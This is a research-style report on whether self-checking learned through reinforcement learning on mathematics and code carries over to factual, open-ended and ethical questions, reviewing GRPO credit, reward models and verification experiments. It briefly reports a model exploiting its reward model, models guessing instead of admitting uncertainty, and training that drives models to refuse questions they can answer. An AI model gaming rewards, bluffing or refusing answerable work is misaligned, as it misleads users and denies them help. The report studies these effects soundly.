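# Does self-checking learned on mathematics and code carry over to questions that cannot be verified?

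## What self-checking is and how models learn it

Self-checking is any step in which a language model examines its own answer or working. The effect of such a step is easy to see on an equation. A model that solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and gets x = 3 can substitute 3 back in, get 9 − 15 + 6 = 0, and keep the answer. If it had got 4, substituting it would have given 2 and exposed the mistake. Suppose a user then asks the same model whether to report a friend who has been padding his expense claims. The model advises reporting him, writes "wait, let me double-check that", goes over the reasons again and gives the same advice. It is harder to tell what this second check did, because there is no equation to test the advice against. The model may have considered something it had missed the first time, or it may only have produced the words that usually go with checking.

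Reasoning models write such phrases most often. These are language models trained to write out a long chain of working, called the reasoning trace, before their answer. Much of that training uses mathematics and code, where a program can grade the result, but people also ask the models all kinds of other questions. Whether self-checking helps with those questions depends first on what the training rewarded.

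### What the training rewards

After pretraining, a model's first and largest round of training on text, developers shape its behaviour in several ways. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, groups these methods by how the model's responses are judged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples. In preference tuning, a learned model scores its responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program, such as a unit test or a check that two answers match exactly.

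In RLVR, a model given a problem x with reference answer y\* produces some working z and a final answer ŷ, and the reward is 1 if ŷ = y\* and 0 otherwise (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Evolution Reasoner*). The reward does not depend on z. For example, one training problem in *One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a polygon with 100 vertices whose x-coordinates add up to 2009. Joining the midpoints of its sides makes a second polygon, joining the midpoints of that one makes a third, and the problem asks for the sum of the third polygon's x-coordinates. The answer is 2009, because taking midpoints leaves the sum unchanged. A response that ends in 2009 gets a reward of 1 whether its working contains a clean proof, three false starts or a lucky guess. According to *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), passing the marker certifies that the end result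 is correct, but not the quality of the reasoning.

So how does a phrase like "wait, let me check" come to profit from a reward that never looks at it? The answer lies in how the training algorithm hands out credit. The most widely used one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each response's reward r with the rest of the group:

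advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 responses are right, the mean is 0.25, and the formula gives each right response an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. As Shi and colleagues stress, the algorithm then applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response. This makes every token in a right response a little more likely and every token in a wrong response a little less likely.

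Suppose the checking phrase appears in three of the four right responses and three of the twelve wrong ones. The upward pushes add up to about 5 and the downward ones to a little under 2, so the phrase becomes more common, even though no rule rewards it directly. If it had appeared in only one of the right responses and three of the wrong ones, the pushes would have cancelled. Checking phrases therefore spread when they appear at a higher rate in right responses than in wrong ones, often because the checks catch mistakes. But a check that rescued the answer gets the same credit as one in a response that would have been right anyway.

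### Where the checking phrases come from

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known account of this process. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, without the usual fine-tuning on human-written solutions first, rewarding it for right answers and for putting its working between the proper tags. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students. The team also counted ten reflective words in the model's traces, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one trace from the middle of training, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes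 "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again.

DeepSeek interpreted this as a strategy the model had developed by itself, given only the right incentives. However, the team doubled the maximum response length around step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so part of the late spike in "wait" may reflect the extra room to write.

Reinforcement learning may not have created the habit of self-checking. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gave 500 competition problems to the pretrained model that DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". DeepSeek notes that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more frequent reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Rethinking Reflection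 in Pre-Training* (2025) gave misleading reasoning to models still in pretraining and found that they could sometimes recover from it. In one example, adding "Wait," to the end of the faulty reasoning was enough to make the model write that it had made a mistake.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, show that how much a model gains from reinforcement learning can depend on how it already behaves. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models of the same size, one Qwen and one Llama, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. (For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) After identical training, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama 30%. Even before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing attempts far more often than Llama did. When the researchers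 first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples of these behaviours, the same reinforcement learning brought it level with Qwen.

Two of their variations are more informative than the headline result. When every example in the set showed the right behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, Llama improved just as much. When the examples held only placeholder text of the same length, its score stayed at around 30 to 35%. So extra length alone did not help, and the model did not need to see checks succeed to pick up the habit, since reinforcement learning could later select the uses that helped. Gandhi and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in some successful attempts. Checking is easy in Countdown, however, because each check only compares a number with the target.

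*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed tracing so far, following the word "wait" through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from pretrained models without the word, accuracy on 500 competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Yet "wait" remained practically absent in 17 of those runs, at below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. The word came from training data instead. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of training, the rate was 0.04 per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 after a further stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning from the finished base model then raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. These comparisons are observational and cover only models of up to 32 billion parameters, well short of the largest systems, doing mathematics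 in English. Still, they fit the earlier findings that models learn the phrases from text and that reinforcement learning makes them more common, leaves them unchanged or removes them, depending on the training recipe.

### Training where no reference answer exists

All of this requires a y\* to compare with, and most questions people ask don't have one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that standard RLVR fails where no program can verify correctness. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second model trained on preferences to score whole responses.

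Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard construction. The training data are pairs of responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. The reward model assigns each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j:

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

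Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead to an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so no score means "correct", and one response can score far higher than another when both are wrong.

DeepSeek used such models when it extended R1-Zero's method to train a general assistant, R1. For helpfulness, it collected 66,000 preference pairs and had another of its language models compare each pair four times with the order shuffled. The resulting reward model scored only the final summary shown to the user, not the reasoning, so a check in the reasoning could affect the helpfulness reward only by changing that summary. DeepSeek also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training. With more steps, the model learned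 to exploit the reward model, and its reward kept rising while its performance on programming contests fell.

Some developers now break the judgment into a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular request, such as factual correctness or tone. This makes the scoring easier to inspect. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, the rubric writer and the judge are both rewarded for agreeing with recorded preferences, so the final standard is still what somebody liked. Substituting an answer back into an equation is a fair guide to whether it will be marked correct, but under a preference reward, a check has to predict what the judge will like. If judges like responses that sound careful, training will reward the model for sounding careful.

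### Three kinds of question the model cannot verify

In this report, a task is unverifiable when the model has no test to run on its answer. This covers three different situations.

One is the factual question that the model must answer from memory. Asked for the birthplace of a minor painter, it can recall the answer a second time or look for a conflict with other things it recalls, but it cannot test the answer as it would test a solution to an equation, by substitution. Researchers can verify the answer because they have an answer key, which they can even use to train the model by RLVR, but the model cannot verify it when answering.

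Open-ended requests have no answer key for the model or for researchers. DeepSeek's training examples include a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The model can easily check the last line, but the poem's quality is a matter of preference, so researchers who want to measure improvement must ask people or another model which version they like better. Scores on open-ended tasks can rise sharply while scores on tasks with a key barely change. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions with a key, R1-Zero scored 30.3% and the finished R1 scored 30.1%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model picks the better of two responses, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

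Other questions are ethical and have no agreed answer, like the one about the friend's expenses. A poll of preferences settles less for these than for poems, since a majority can prefer an answer and still be wrong. Developers can write rules and train models to follow them. DeepSeek had 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its own guidelines, so a check can compare a response against those guidelines.

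In all three situations, the model uses its own judgment as the test. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies models that score their own responses during training, explains that this judgment starts from the same biases as the answers, so a model may be most overconfident about the responses it produces most readily. Without correction, such training can end with the model approving nearly everything it writes. A model can also make arithmetic mistakes when it checks a solution by substituting 3 into an equation, but the substitution is a separate calculation, and a wrong root will usually fail it.

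### Four things that could carry over

Transfer means that training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another. With self-checking, at least four things might transfer, and some could transfer without the others.

Four things could carry over from mathematics and code to questions that cannot be verified. The first is wording, such as writing "wait" and "let me verify" on ethical questions as the model does on algebra. The second is error detection, meaning that the checks flag actual mistakes and not correct work. The third is improvement, meaning that answers are better than they would have been without the check. The fourth is calibration, meaning that when the model gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, it is right about 80% of the time.

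Even within mathematics, a model's answers can improve as it stops using the language of self-checking. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 traces full of "wait", until it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, while the word disappeared, with no occurrence in three million tokens. Gandhi and colleagues saw something similar late in Qwen's training, when it stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked.

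To test error detection, Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic mistakes into partial solutions and measured how often "wait" followed. In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made "wait" a better signal of errors, raising its rate after a mistake from 47.1% to 73.7%, but false alarms after correct work also rose, from 19.9% to 25.4%. *FABSVer* (2026), however, cites several studies in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) made models better at solving problems but left them without a robust ability to verify their own solutions. Even a check that flags an error may not change the answer, since many checks in reasoning traces leave it as it was.

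Studies of transfer mostly measure one or two of these four, and often use only a general term such as "reflection" or "self-verification". A paper that counts phrases and a paper that scores answers can report opposite results about the same model and both be right. The choice of measure also depends on the kind of question. Anyone can count the word "wait" in advice about a friend, but a researcher needs to know what a mistake would look like to tell whether the check caught an error, improved the advice or justified the model's confidence in it. On ethical questions, people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

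## When a second look improves an answer: the theory

A check can lead a model to fix a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Whether checking helps overall depends on how often each happens, and can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### The value of a check

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. A check then flags a wrong answer with probability d (the detection rate) and a right answer with probability f (the false-alarm rate). If the check flags the answer, the model tries again and gets it right with probability r. Otherwise, the model keeps its first answer.

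Accuracy goes up when the first answer was wrong, the check flagged it and the new answer is right, which has probability (1 − p)·d·r. It goes down when the first answer was right, the check flagged it anyway and the new answer is wrong, which has probability p·f·(1 − r). So:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·d·r − p·f·(1 − r)

If a model answers 1,000 questions with p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, it starts with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. With d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the check flags 240 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones. Half of the new attempts succeed and half fail, so the model repairs 120 wrong answers and spoils 35 right ones, and accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.785. If d and f are both 0.2, the check flags 60 wrong answers and 140 right ones. The model then repairs 30 and spoils 70, and accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.66.

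Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

d/f = p·(1 − r) / ((1 − p)·r)

Here the break-even ratio is 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33. To improve accuracy, the check has to flag wrong answers at more than 2.33 times the rate it flags right ones, because the model starts with more right answers than wrong ones. The ratio rises as the model improves. At p = 0.95, with r still 0.5, it is 19, and the check that added 8.5 percentage points in the first case would lower accuracy by 2.75 points.

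Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use an equivalent formula to work out what happens when a model checks again and again. If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy approaches a limit that doesn't depend on where it started:

limit = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

The limit is 0.89 for the good check above and 0.5 for the check with d = f. The second limit equals r because a check that can't tell right answers from wrong ones eventually replaces every first answer with a second attempt. Across eight models and eight sets of questions, the curves Yang and colleagues predicted from one round closely matched the results over five rounds. They tested models by asking the same question again, and did not test the checks inside a long reasoning trace.

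For simplicity, the formula uses one r for all flagged answers, although a model will probably do better on a second try at a question it first got right. It also treats each answer separately. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that a model revising many attempts and taking the most common result can still become more accurate when revision makes more individual answers wrong than it corrects.

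### What makes a check informative

For d to exceed f, something in the check has to come out differently when the answer is wrong. Substituting a root into an equation or running a program on test cases can provide such a check. The check must be independent of the first answer, meaning that a mistake in the answer doesn't bring a matching mistake in the check. Even running code can lack this independence. If a model misreads a task and writes tests from the same misreading, the program can pass them all and still be wrong.

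Rereading is a much less independent check. A model that learned the wrong birthplace for a painter will probably recall the same wrong town when it checks. If it gave advice about the friend's expense claims without considering that his manager might have approved them, rereading its reasons may not bring up that possibility. Rereading can still catch a contradiction or a slip in the wording, but it is likely to miss whatever the model didn't know or consider the first time.

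Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revise their answers without outside help. One task was a logic puzzle, hard to solve but easy to check, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. On these puzzles, revision by Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17.9% of all answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected 12.75% of answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong. On the benchmark, revision helped more with the kinds of task that two other language models rated as easier to verify. However, the puzzles and the benchmark used different prompts, so verifiability may not explain the whole gap between them.

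The word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, has no single correct move. Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, as the formula would predict for a check that flags nearly everything. But the other four models improved, so open-endedness alone doesn't make revision harmful.

A second look can help even with facts recalled from memory, because a model that is guessing often guesses differently each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each of four models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise. With this check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its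 right answers from 49% to 42%. By these figures, the check flagged about 68% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones, a ratio of nearly 5.

So accuracy fell even though d was well above f, because the model declined to answer when the check flagged a problem. That makes r zero, and under the formula accuracy can then only fall. In another version, the researchers told the models to always answer and to pick the better of their two attempts, which raised accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The models could often detect an unreliable answer by comparing two attempts, but they seldom had a better one to replace it with. On facts like these, a check is mostly useful for deciding when not to answer.

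### Is judging easier than producing?

People who expect self-checking to transfer often argue that judging an answer is easier than producing one. It is hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but easy to confirm that 89 × 97 works. Similarly, many people can recognise a good painting without being able to paint one. If this holds generally, a model should be able to catch many of its own mistakes on any subject.

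Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the SimpleQA paper, prove a result that seems to support this. They turn a pretrained model into a judge by having it accept any response to which it gives more than a certain probability. They then test the judge on an even mix of valid responses and random errors, and show that, apart from some correction terms that are usually small:

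error rate when producing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The inequality still allows a model that gets nearly every answer wrong to judge answers no better than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time on such a test. That is roughly what happens with facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people, because a model that never learned the date can neither produce nor recognise it. Kalai and colleagues also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

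The test is also easier than self-checking because the judge in the theorem faces random errors, while a model checking itself has to catch errors it rated plausible enough to write.

Judging an answer is easier when there is a quick test, such as multiplication, that doesn't require knowing how to find the answer. A model working from memory has no such test for an obscure fact. For a moral question it has only partial tests, such as looking for contradictions, because seeing that advice overlooks something important takes much the same understanding as giving good advice. Even where a quick test exists, a model may not learn to use it well. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training small models to solve mathematics problems did not reliably make them better at judging solutions.

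Recognising the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than producing or judging an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper for general readers, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say that it doesn't know, but a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

### Why marking final answers need not teach checking or restraint

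A model rewarded for right final answers can improve by checking better, with a higher d or a lower f, or by getting more first answers right, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Getting more first answers right makes checking less valuable, as the case with p = 0.95 shows. If the remaining flagged questions are hard and r stays low, training may discourage checks that used to help. This is one possible reason the word "wait" disappeared from Kou and colleagues' small model while its accuracy rose.

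The same reward also favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. If an answer has probability q of being right, then under 1-or-0 marking it scores q on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever q is above zero. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who compete on those scores also have a reason to prefer models that guess.

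Their remedy is an old one from school examinations. If a wrong answer costs c points, a right one earns 1 and declining earns 0, then answering earns q − c·(1 − q) on average. This is positive only when:

q > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question so that a model can adjust to it. In the SimpleQA experiment, GPT-5's check lowers accuracy but raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when the penalty is 1.

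Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that incentives can't give a model an ability it lacks. They argue that a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal sign that it has run out of facts. In their experiments on rivers and philosophers, an external program checked each answer against a structured database and blocked any it couldn't confirm, which kept out all false answers. But the program worked because it had access to the facts, which doesn't show that a model has no sign of its own ignorance. The SimpleQA result suggests that models do have some sign, since GPT-5's two answers disagreed far more often when the first was wrong. The objection is stronger for wrong answers that the model gave twice, because a penalty can only make a model act on doubts it already has.

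Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalties can also go wrong in training. Suppose a model starts by answering almost everything and loses points on average. Training then pushes it to answer less. If one tendency to answer governs many questions, the model also starts declining questions it would get right. As answers become rarer, the reward has less and less effect on that tendency, as does the term in the training objective that normally pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. The average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress, while the model moves towards refusing everything. In their experiments, models stopped answering questions they could still solve, and this happened within ten training steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" under rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

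GRPO, which scores each response against its group, can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If 15 of 16 responses decline to answer and the other is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −3.87 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the penalty. A lone right answer gets +3.87. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%, whatever threshold the developers intended. *EchoSpec* (2026) proves that the penalty cancels in any group that mixes wrong answers with refusals and has no right answers. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always answer and state its confidence, rewarding accurate confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

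### Two rival predictions

Training on mathematics and code might teach a model a general skill at detecting errors, such as noticing when a step doesn't follow, when two statements conflict or when an answer came too easily. If so, the training should also raise d more than f on other subjects. The transfer should be partial, since those subjects offer fewer independent tests. On obscure facts, where r is low, the model should mainly get better at judging when to doubt its answers. On the question about the friend's expenses, it should be more likely to reconsider advice that contradicts itself than advice that is consistent.

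Alternatively, the model might learn mathematical tests and a style of writing about them. The tests would not help with the friend's expenses, so only the style would carry over. The model would write "wait, let me double-check" there too, but no more often after bad advice than after good. If it then kept its answer, the check would change nothing. If it reconsidered at random, d would equal f, and accuracy would fall whenever second attempts were less reliable than first ones.

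Both accounts could be partly right, since some habits that help in mathematics, such as rereading the question, are useful in almost any subject. Both also predict more checking phrases outside mathematics, so researchers can tell the two accounts apart only by comparing d with f on other subjects.

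## Training experiments in mathematics: does learning to solve teach a model to check?

A checking skill can carry over from mathematics to recalled facts or ethical advice only if training on mathematics teaches that skill. It therefore makes sense to ask first whether models that learn to solve mathematics problems also get better at checking mathematics.

### Solvers and judges

Chen and colleagues compared training a model to solve problems with training it to check solutions. They took three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained two copies of each on the same set of about 17,000 problems. One copy, the solver, earned a reward when its final answer was right. The other, the judge, received a problem with one of its own solutions and earned a reward only for saying correctly whether the solution was right.

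The judge was trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Otherwise, it could have earned most of the reward early in training by calling every answer wrong, since most of a small model's answers are wrong at that stage, and later by calling every answer right. At each step, the current model answered a batch of problems several times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong answers, along with any problem on which every attempt had failed, since such problems were probably too hard for the model. From the rest, they drew a balanced batch that covered many different problems.

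After training, every model judged solutions that a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written. The trained copies also solved problems from six mathematics test sets. The table gives the share of correct judgments, the average share of problems solved and the average response length in tokens.

| Size | Judging: untrained | Judging: solver | Judging: judge | Solving: solver | Solving: judge | Tokens: solver | Tokens: judge |
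|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Learning to solve changed judging accuracy by +0.4 and −4.6 points in the two smaller models and by +4.4 points in the 7B model. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving does not bring better checking. The smaller models' results fit that conclusion, but the 7B solver gained almost as much as the 7B model trained to judge. The study covers only small models doing mathematics, so it doesn't show whether larger solvers learn to check. Judging accuracy also combines detections and false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the 7B solver caught more mistakes or just approved more good solutions.

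More surprisingly, the judges solved about as many problems as the solvers, although they were never rewarded for solving. But the solvers may have been easy to match. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2%, the solver 54.2% and the judge 55.2% when each model answered every problem many times and its most common answer was graded.

The judges also wrote much less. Chen and colleagues think this is because a judge checks its work only when it suspects a mistake. To test this, they collected an untrained 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 turn them into partial solutions with planted mistakes, and asked each model to continue from there. The judge-trained model reached the right answer clearly more often than the untrained model, and the solver only slightly more often. A model could also succeed by starting over without noticing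 the mistake, so the test measures recovery more than detection. In another test, the 1.5B models used their own verdicts to weight the vote on MATH500, and the judge gained 1.2 points while the solver lost 1.2.

### Why solvers approve their own mistakes

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a second set of solvers, Qwen2.5 models of the same three sizes, on mathematics problems and then asked them to grade their own solutions. The 1.5B solver got 55.3% of MATH500 right and graded 54.1% of its solutions correctly. On the much harder AIME 2024, it got 2.1% right and graded 5.0% correctly. Its two scores were within five points of each other on all five test sets. A model that approves everything it writes grades correctly exactly as often as it answers correctly, so this solver was apparently approving nearly everything, a habit that *FABSVer* also describes as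 common. Such a check has a detection rate close to zero, so it can hardly improve an answer.

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on models small enough for the researchers to grade every check. The models had 1 to 16 million parameters, used no natural language, and did only long multiplication and Sudoku. They first learned from labelled examples to mark each of their own steps as right or wrong and to retry the steps they marked wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them only for correct final answers.

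In multiplication, this made the models reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones, so they became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited attempts, retrying helps as long as the model rejects wrong steps at a higher rate than correct ones. But attempts are limited in training, and rejecting a correct step wastes one. Leniency is also easy to learn, since it may take only a small adjustment to the network's last layer.

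In the same experiments, reinforcement learning led the models to check far more often, especially on long multiplications, when their sampling during training was more random. With less random sampling, checking stayed rare. The experiments show that a reward for right answers can increase checking without making the checks more accurate, though models this small may not behave like large language models.

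### Judging answers in four subjects

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 14 million examples, then trained separate copies with reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following or the use of office tools. Each copy judged its own answers in two tests. In one, it saw the question and the final answer. In the other, it saw the question and the reasoning without the final answer, and judged whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. Both prompts included an instruction not to solve the problem.

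The table shows how training on mathematics changed the results, as percentages before and after.

| Subject and test | Answers right | Judging from the final answer | Judging from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 56.0 → 77.7 | 72.9 → 81.2 | 91.8 → 93.8 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 → 59.6 | 84.4 → 87.2 | 95.7 → 93.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.7 → 58.5 | 48.3 → 60.9 | 73.4 → 56.2 |
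| Instruction following (IFEval) | 79.5 → 80.6 | 81.6 → 77.8 | 72.3 → 64.2 |

The model seems to get better at judging from the final answer in three subjects. But unlike Chen and colleagues, who balanced right and wrong answers in training, the researchers apparently did not balance them, so a model could raise its judging score by answering better and approving everything. Before training, the model's judgments in mathematics scored 17 points higher than approving every answer would have, but afterwards they scored less than 4 points higher. The same effect could produce much of the positive correlation (0.63) that *To Mix or To Merge* reports between solving and this kind of judging.

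The drops in the last column are harder to explain away. After training on mathematics, the model answered many more science questions correctly but became much worse at judging its reasoning about them. On instruction following, it answered about as well as before, but its score for judging its own reasoning fell by 8 points.

Seeing the reasoning helps a judge in mathematics because a final answer such as 204 shows almost nothing about how the model got there. Without solving the problem, the judge can only guess whether 204 is right, but in the reasoning it can find the line where a sign changed or a case went missing. In instruction following, the mistake may appear only in the response. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points, the reasoning may contain the sentence "I will output exactly three bullet points" while the response contains four. A judge that reads only the reasoning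 will approve that response.

But false approvals can't explain all the errors. The mathematics-trained model misjudged about 36% of its IFEval answers, while only about 19% were wrong if it answered as well here as on the solving test. Even if it approved every wrong answer, it must also have rejected many right ones. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed the model to reject the reasoning if it couldn't tell, and a judge that can't see the response often can't check requirements such as having three bullet points.

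The copy trained on office tools had the best results. Its answers in the four subjects improved modestly, but its score for judging from the reasoning rose from 73.4% to 81.1% in science and from 72.3% to 88.5% in instruction following. During training, it called tools over several turns, saw what each call returned, and earned a reward if the final state of the workplace was correct. The researchers think this gives a model practice in noticing when a step has gone wrong. The result is evidence that checking can transfer from a verifiable task, but it comes from one small model and one prompt for each kind of judging.

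Training on all five areas at once had the opposite effect. The resulting model got 93.5% of IFEval right but correctly judged its reasoning only 27.5% of the time, so it must have rejected most of its own successful attempts.

### Rewarding the check directly

If rewarding right answers doesn't reliably teach a model to check, developers can reward checking as well. RISE, a method from Liu, Liang and colleagues, rewards both in a single training run. In each round, the model attempts 1,024 problems. 128 of the model's solutions then become grading tasks, where it must predict the score that the marking program gave.

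Compared with the solvers trained only on right answers, RISE raised average grading accuracy from 26.8% to 74.5% at 1.5B, from 35.8% to 74.3% at 3B and from 46.6% to 69.2% at 7B. A model could get part of this gain without learning to check. The 1.5B model solved only 24.4% of the problems, so it could have graded up to about 76% correctly by calling every solution wrong. On AIME, about 97% of its answers were wrong, so its grading accuracy of 85.0% was lower than it would have got by rejecting them all. MATH500 is a better test because the model solved about half of the problems, so calling every solution right or every solution wrong would not score much above 55%. RISE reached 75.9% on it, against 54.1% for the plain solver, so the model did learn to tell many of its right solutions from its wrong ones.

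One of their examples shows how the quality of a check can differ. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The plain 7B solver answered 222, wrote "Let's verify" and confirmed that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3. But a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, and the check left that out just as the solution had. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it was divisible by 10 and by 3, which is enough. (It had already found the right answer, so this was a confirmatory check that would have caught the other model's mistake.)

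Better grading improved solving only slightly, by 0.4 points at 1.5B, 1.0 at 3B and 1.2 at 7B. RISE worked better when the model graded its current solutions than when it graded a stored set from a finished solver. It is unknown whether the gains extend beyond mathematics, because the researchers tested only mathematics and list code and physics as future work.

A model can't learn what to fix from a verdict of "wrong" alone. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) studied a loop in which one copy of a model writes a solution, another accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the first tries again, for up to 20 rounds. With Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems, ordinary solver training and rewarding correct verdicts each improved the model's checking of its own work only slightly.

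A mistake is easier to find with a correct solution at hand, so one method has a model criticise an attempt while it can see a reference solution, then trains the same model to give similar criticism without the reference. On problems that the original model solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy after criticism and retrying rose from 20.6% to 27.4%. Some of the gain came from better explanations of the errors, since trained criticism still added 3.2 points over untrained criticism when the true verdicts were supplied. The training raised both the chance of catching an error and the chance that a second attempt succeeds.

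Wu and Raghunathan then applied the recipe to hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 11.4% to 42.4%, and they suggest that the weakness they are fixing is general. This shows that the recipe works in a second subject, but it doesn't show that a checker trained on mathematics would work there. The recipe also needs a reference solution, which the question about the friend's expense claims doesn't have. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the recipe can work for code or open-ended reasoning.

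### Judge-trained models on other tasks

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a mathematics judge on other subjects. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 145 steps to judge mathematics solutions, then for 105 steps to solve problems. They trained a comparison model for all 250 steps on solving. The average score on five tests of science, instruction following, coding, general knowledge and logic puzzles was 74.5% before either kind of training, 73.7% after solving alone, and 78.1% after judging followed by solving. The model trained to judge first had its largest advantage on instruction following, where it scored 86.4% and the comparison model scored 79.9%.

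So learning to judge mathematics improved answers in other subjects, while learning only to solve it did not. The reason is less clear, because Duo and colleagues didn't measure whether the model had become better at spotting mistakes in those subjects, only whether its answers improved. Their results also complicate Chen and colleagues' explanation for the shorter responses. On AIME 2024, judge training alone lengthened responses slightly, from 20,800 to 22,400 tokens. Responses became much shorter only after the solver training that followed.

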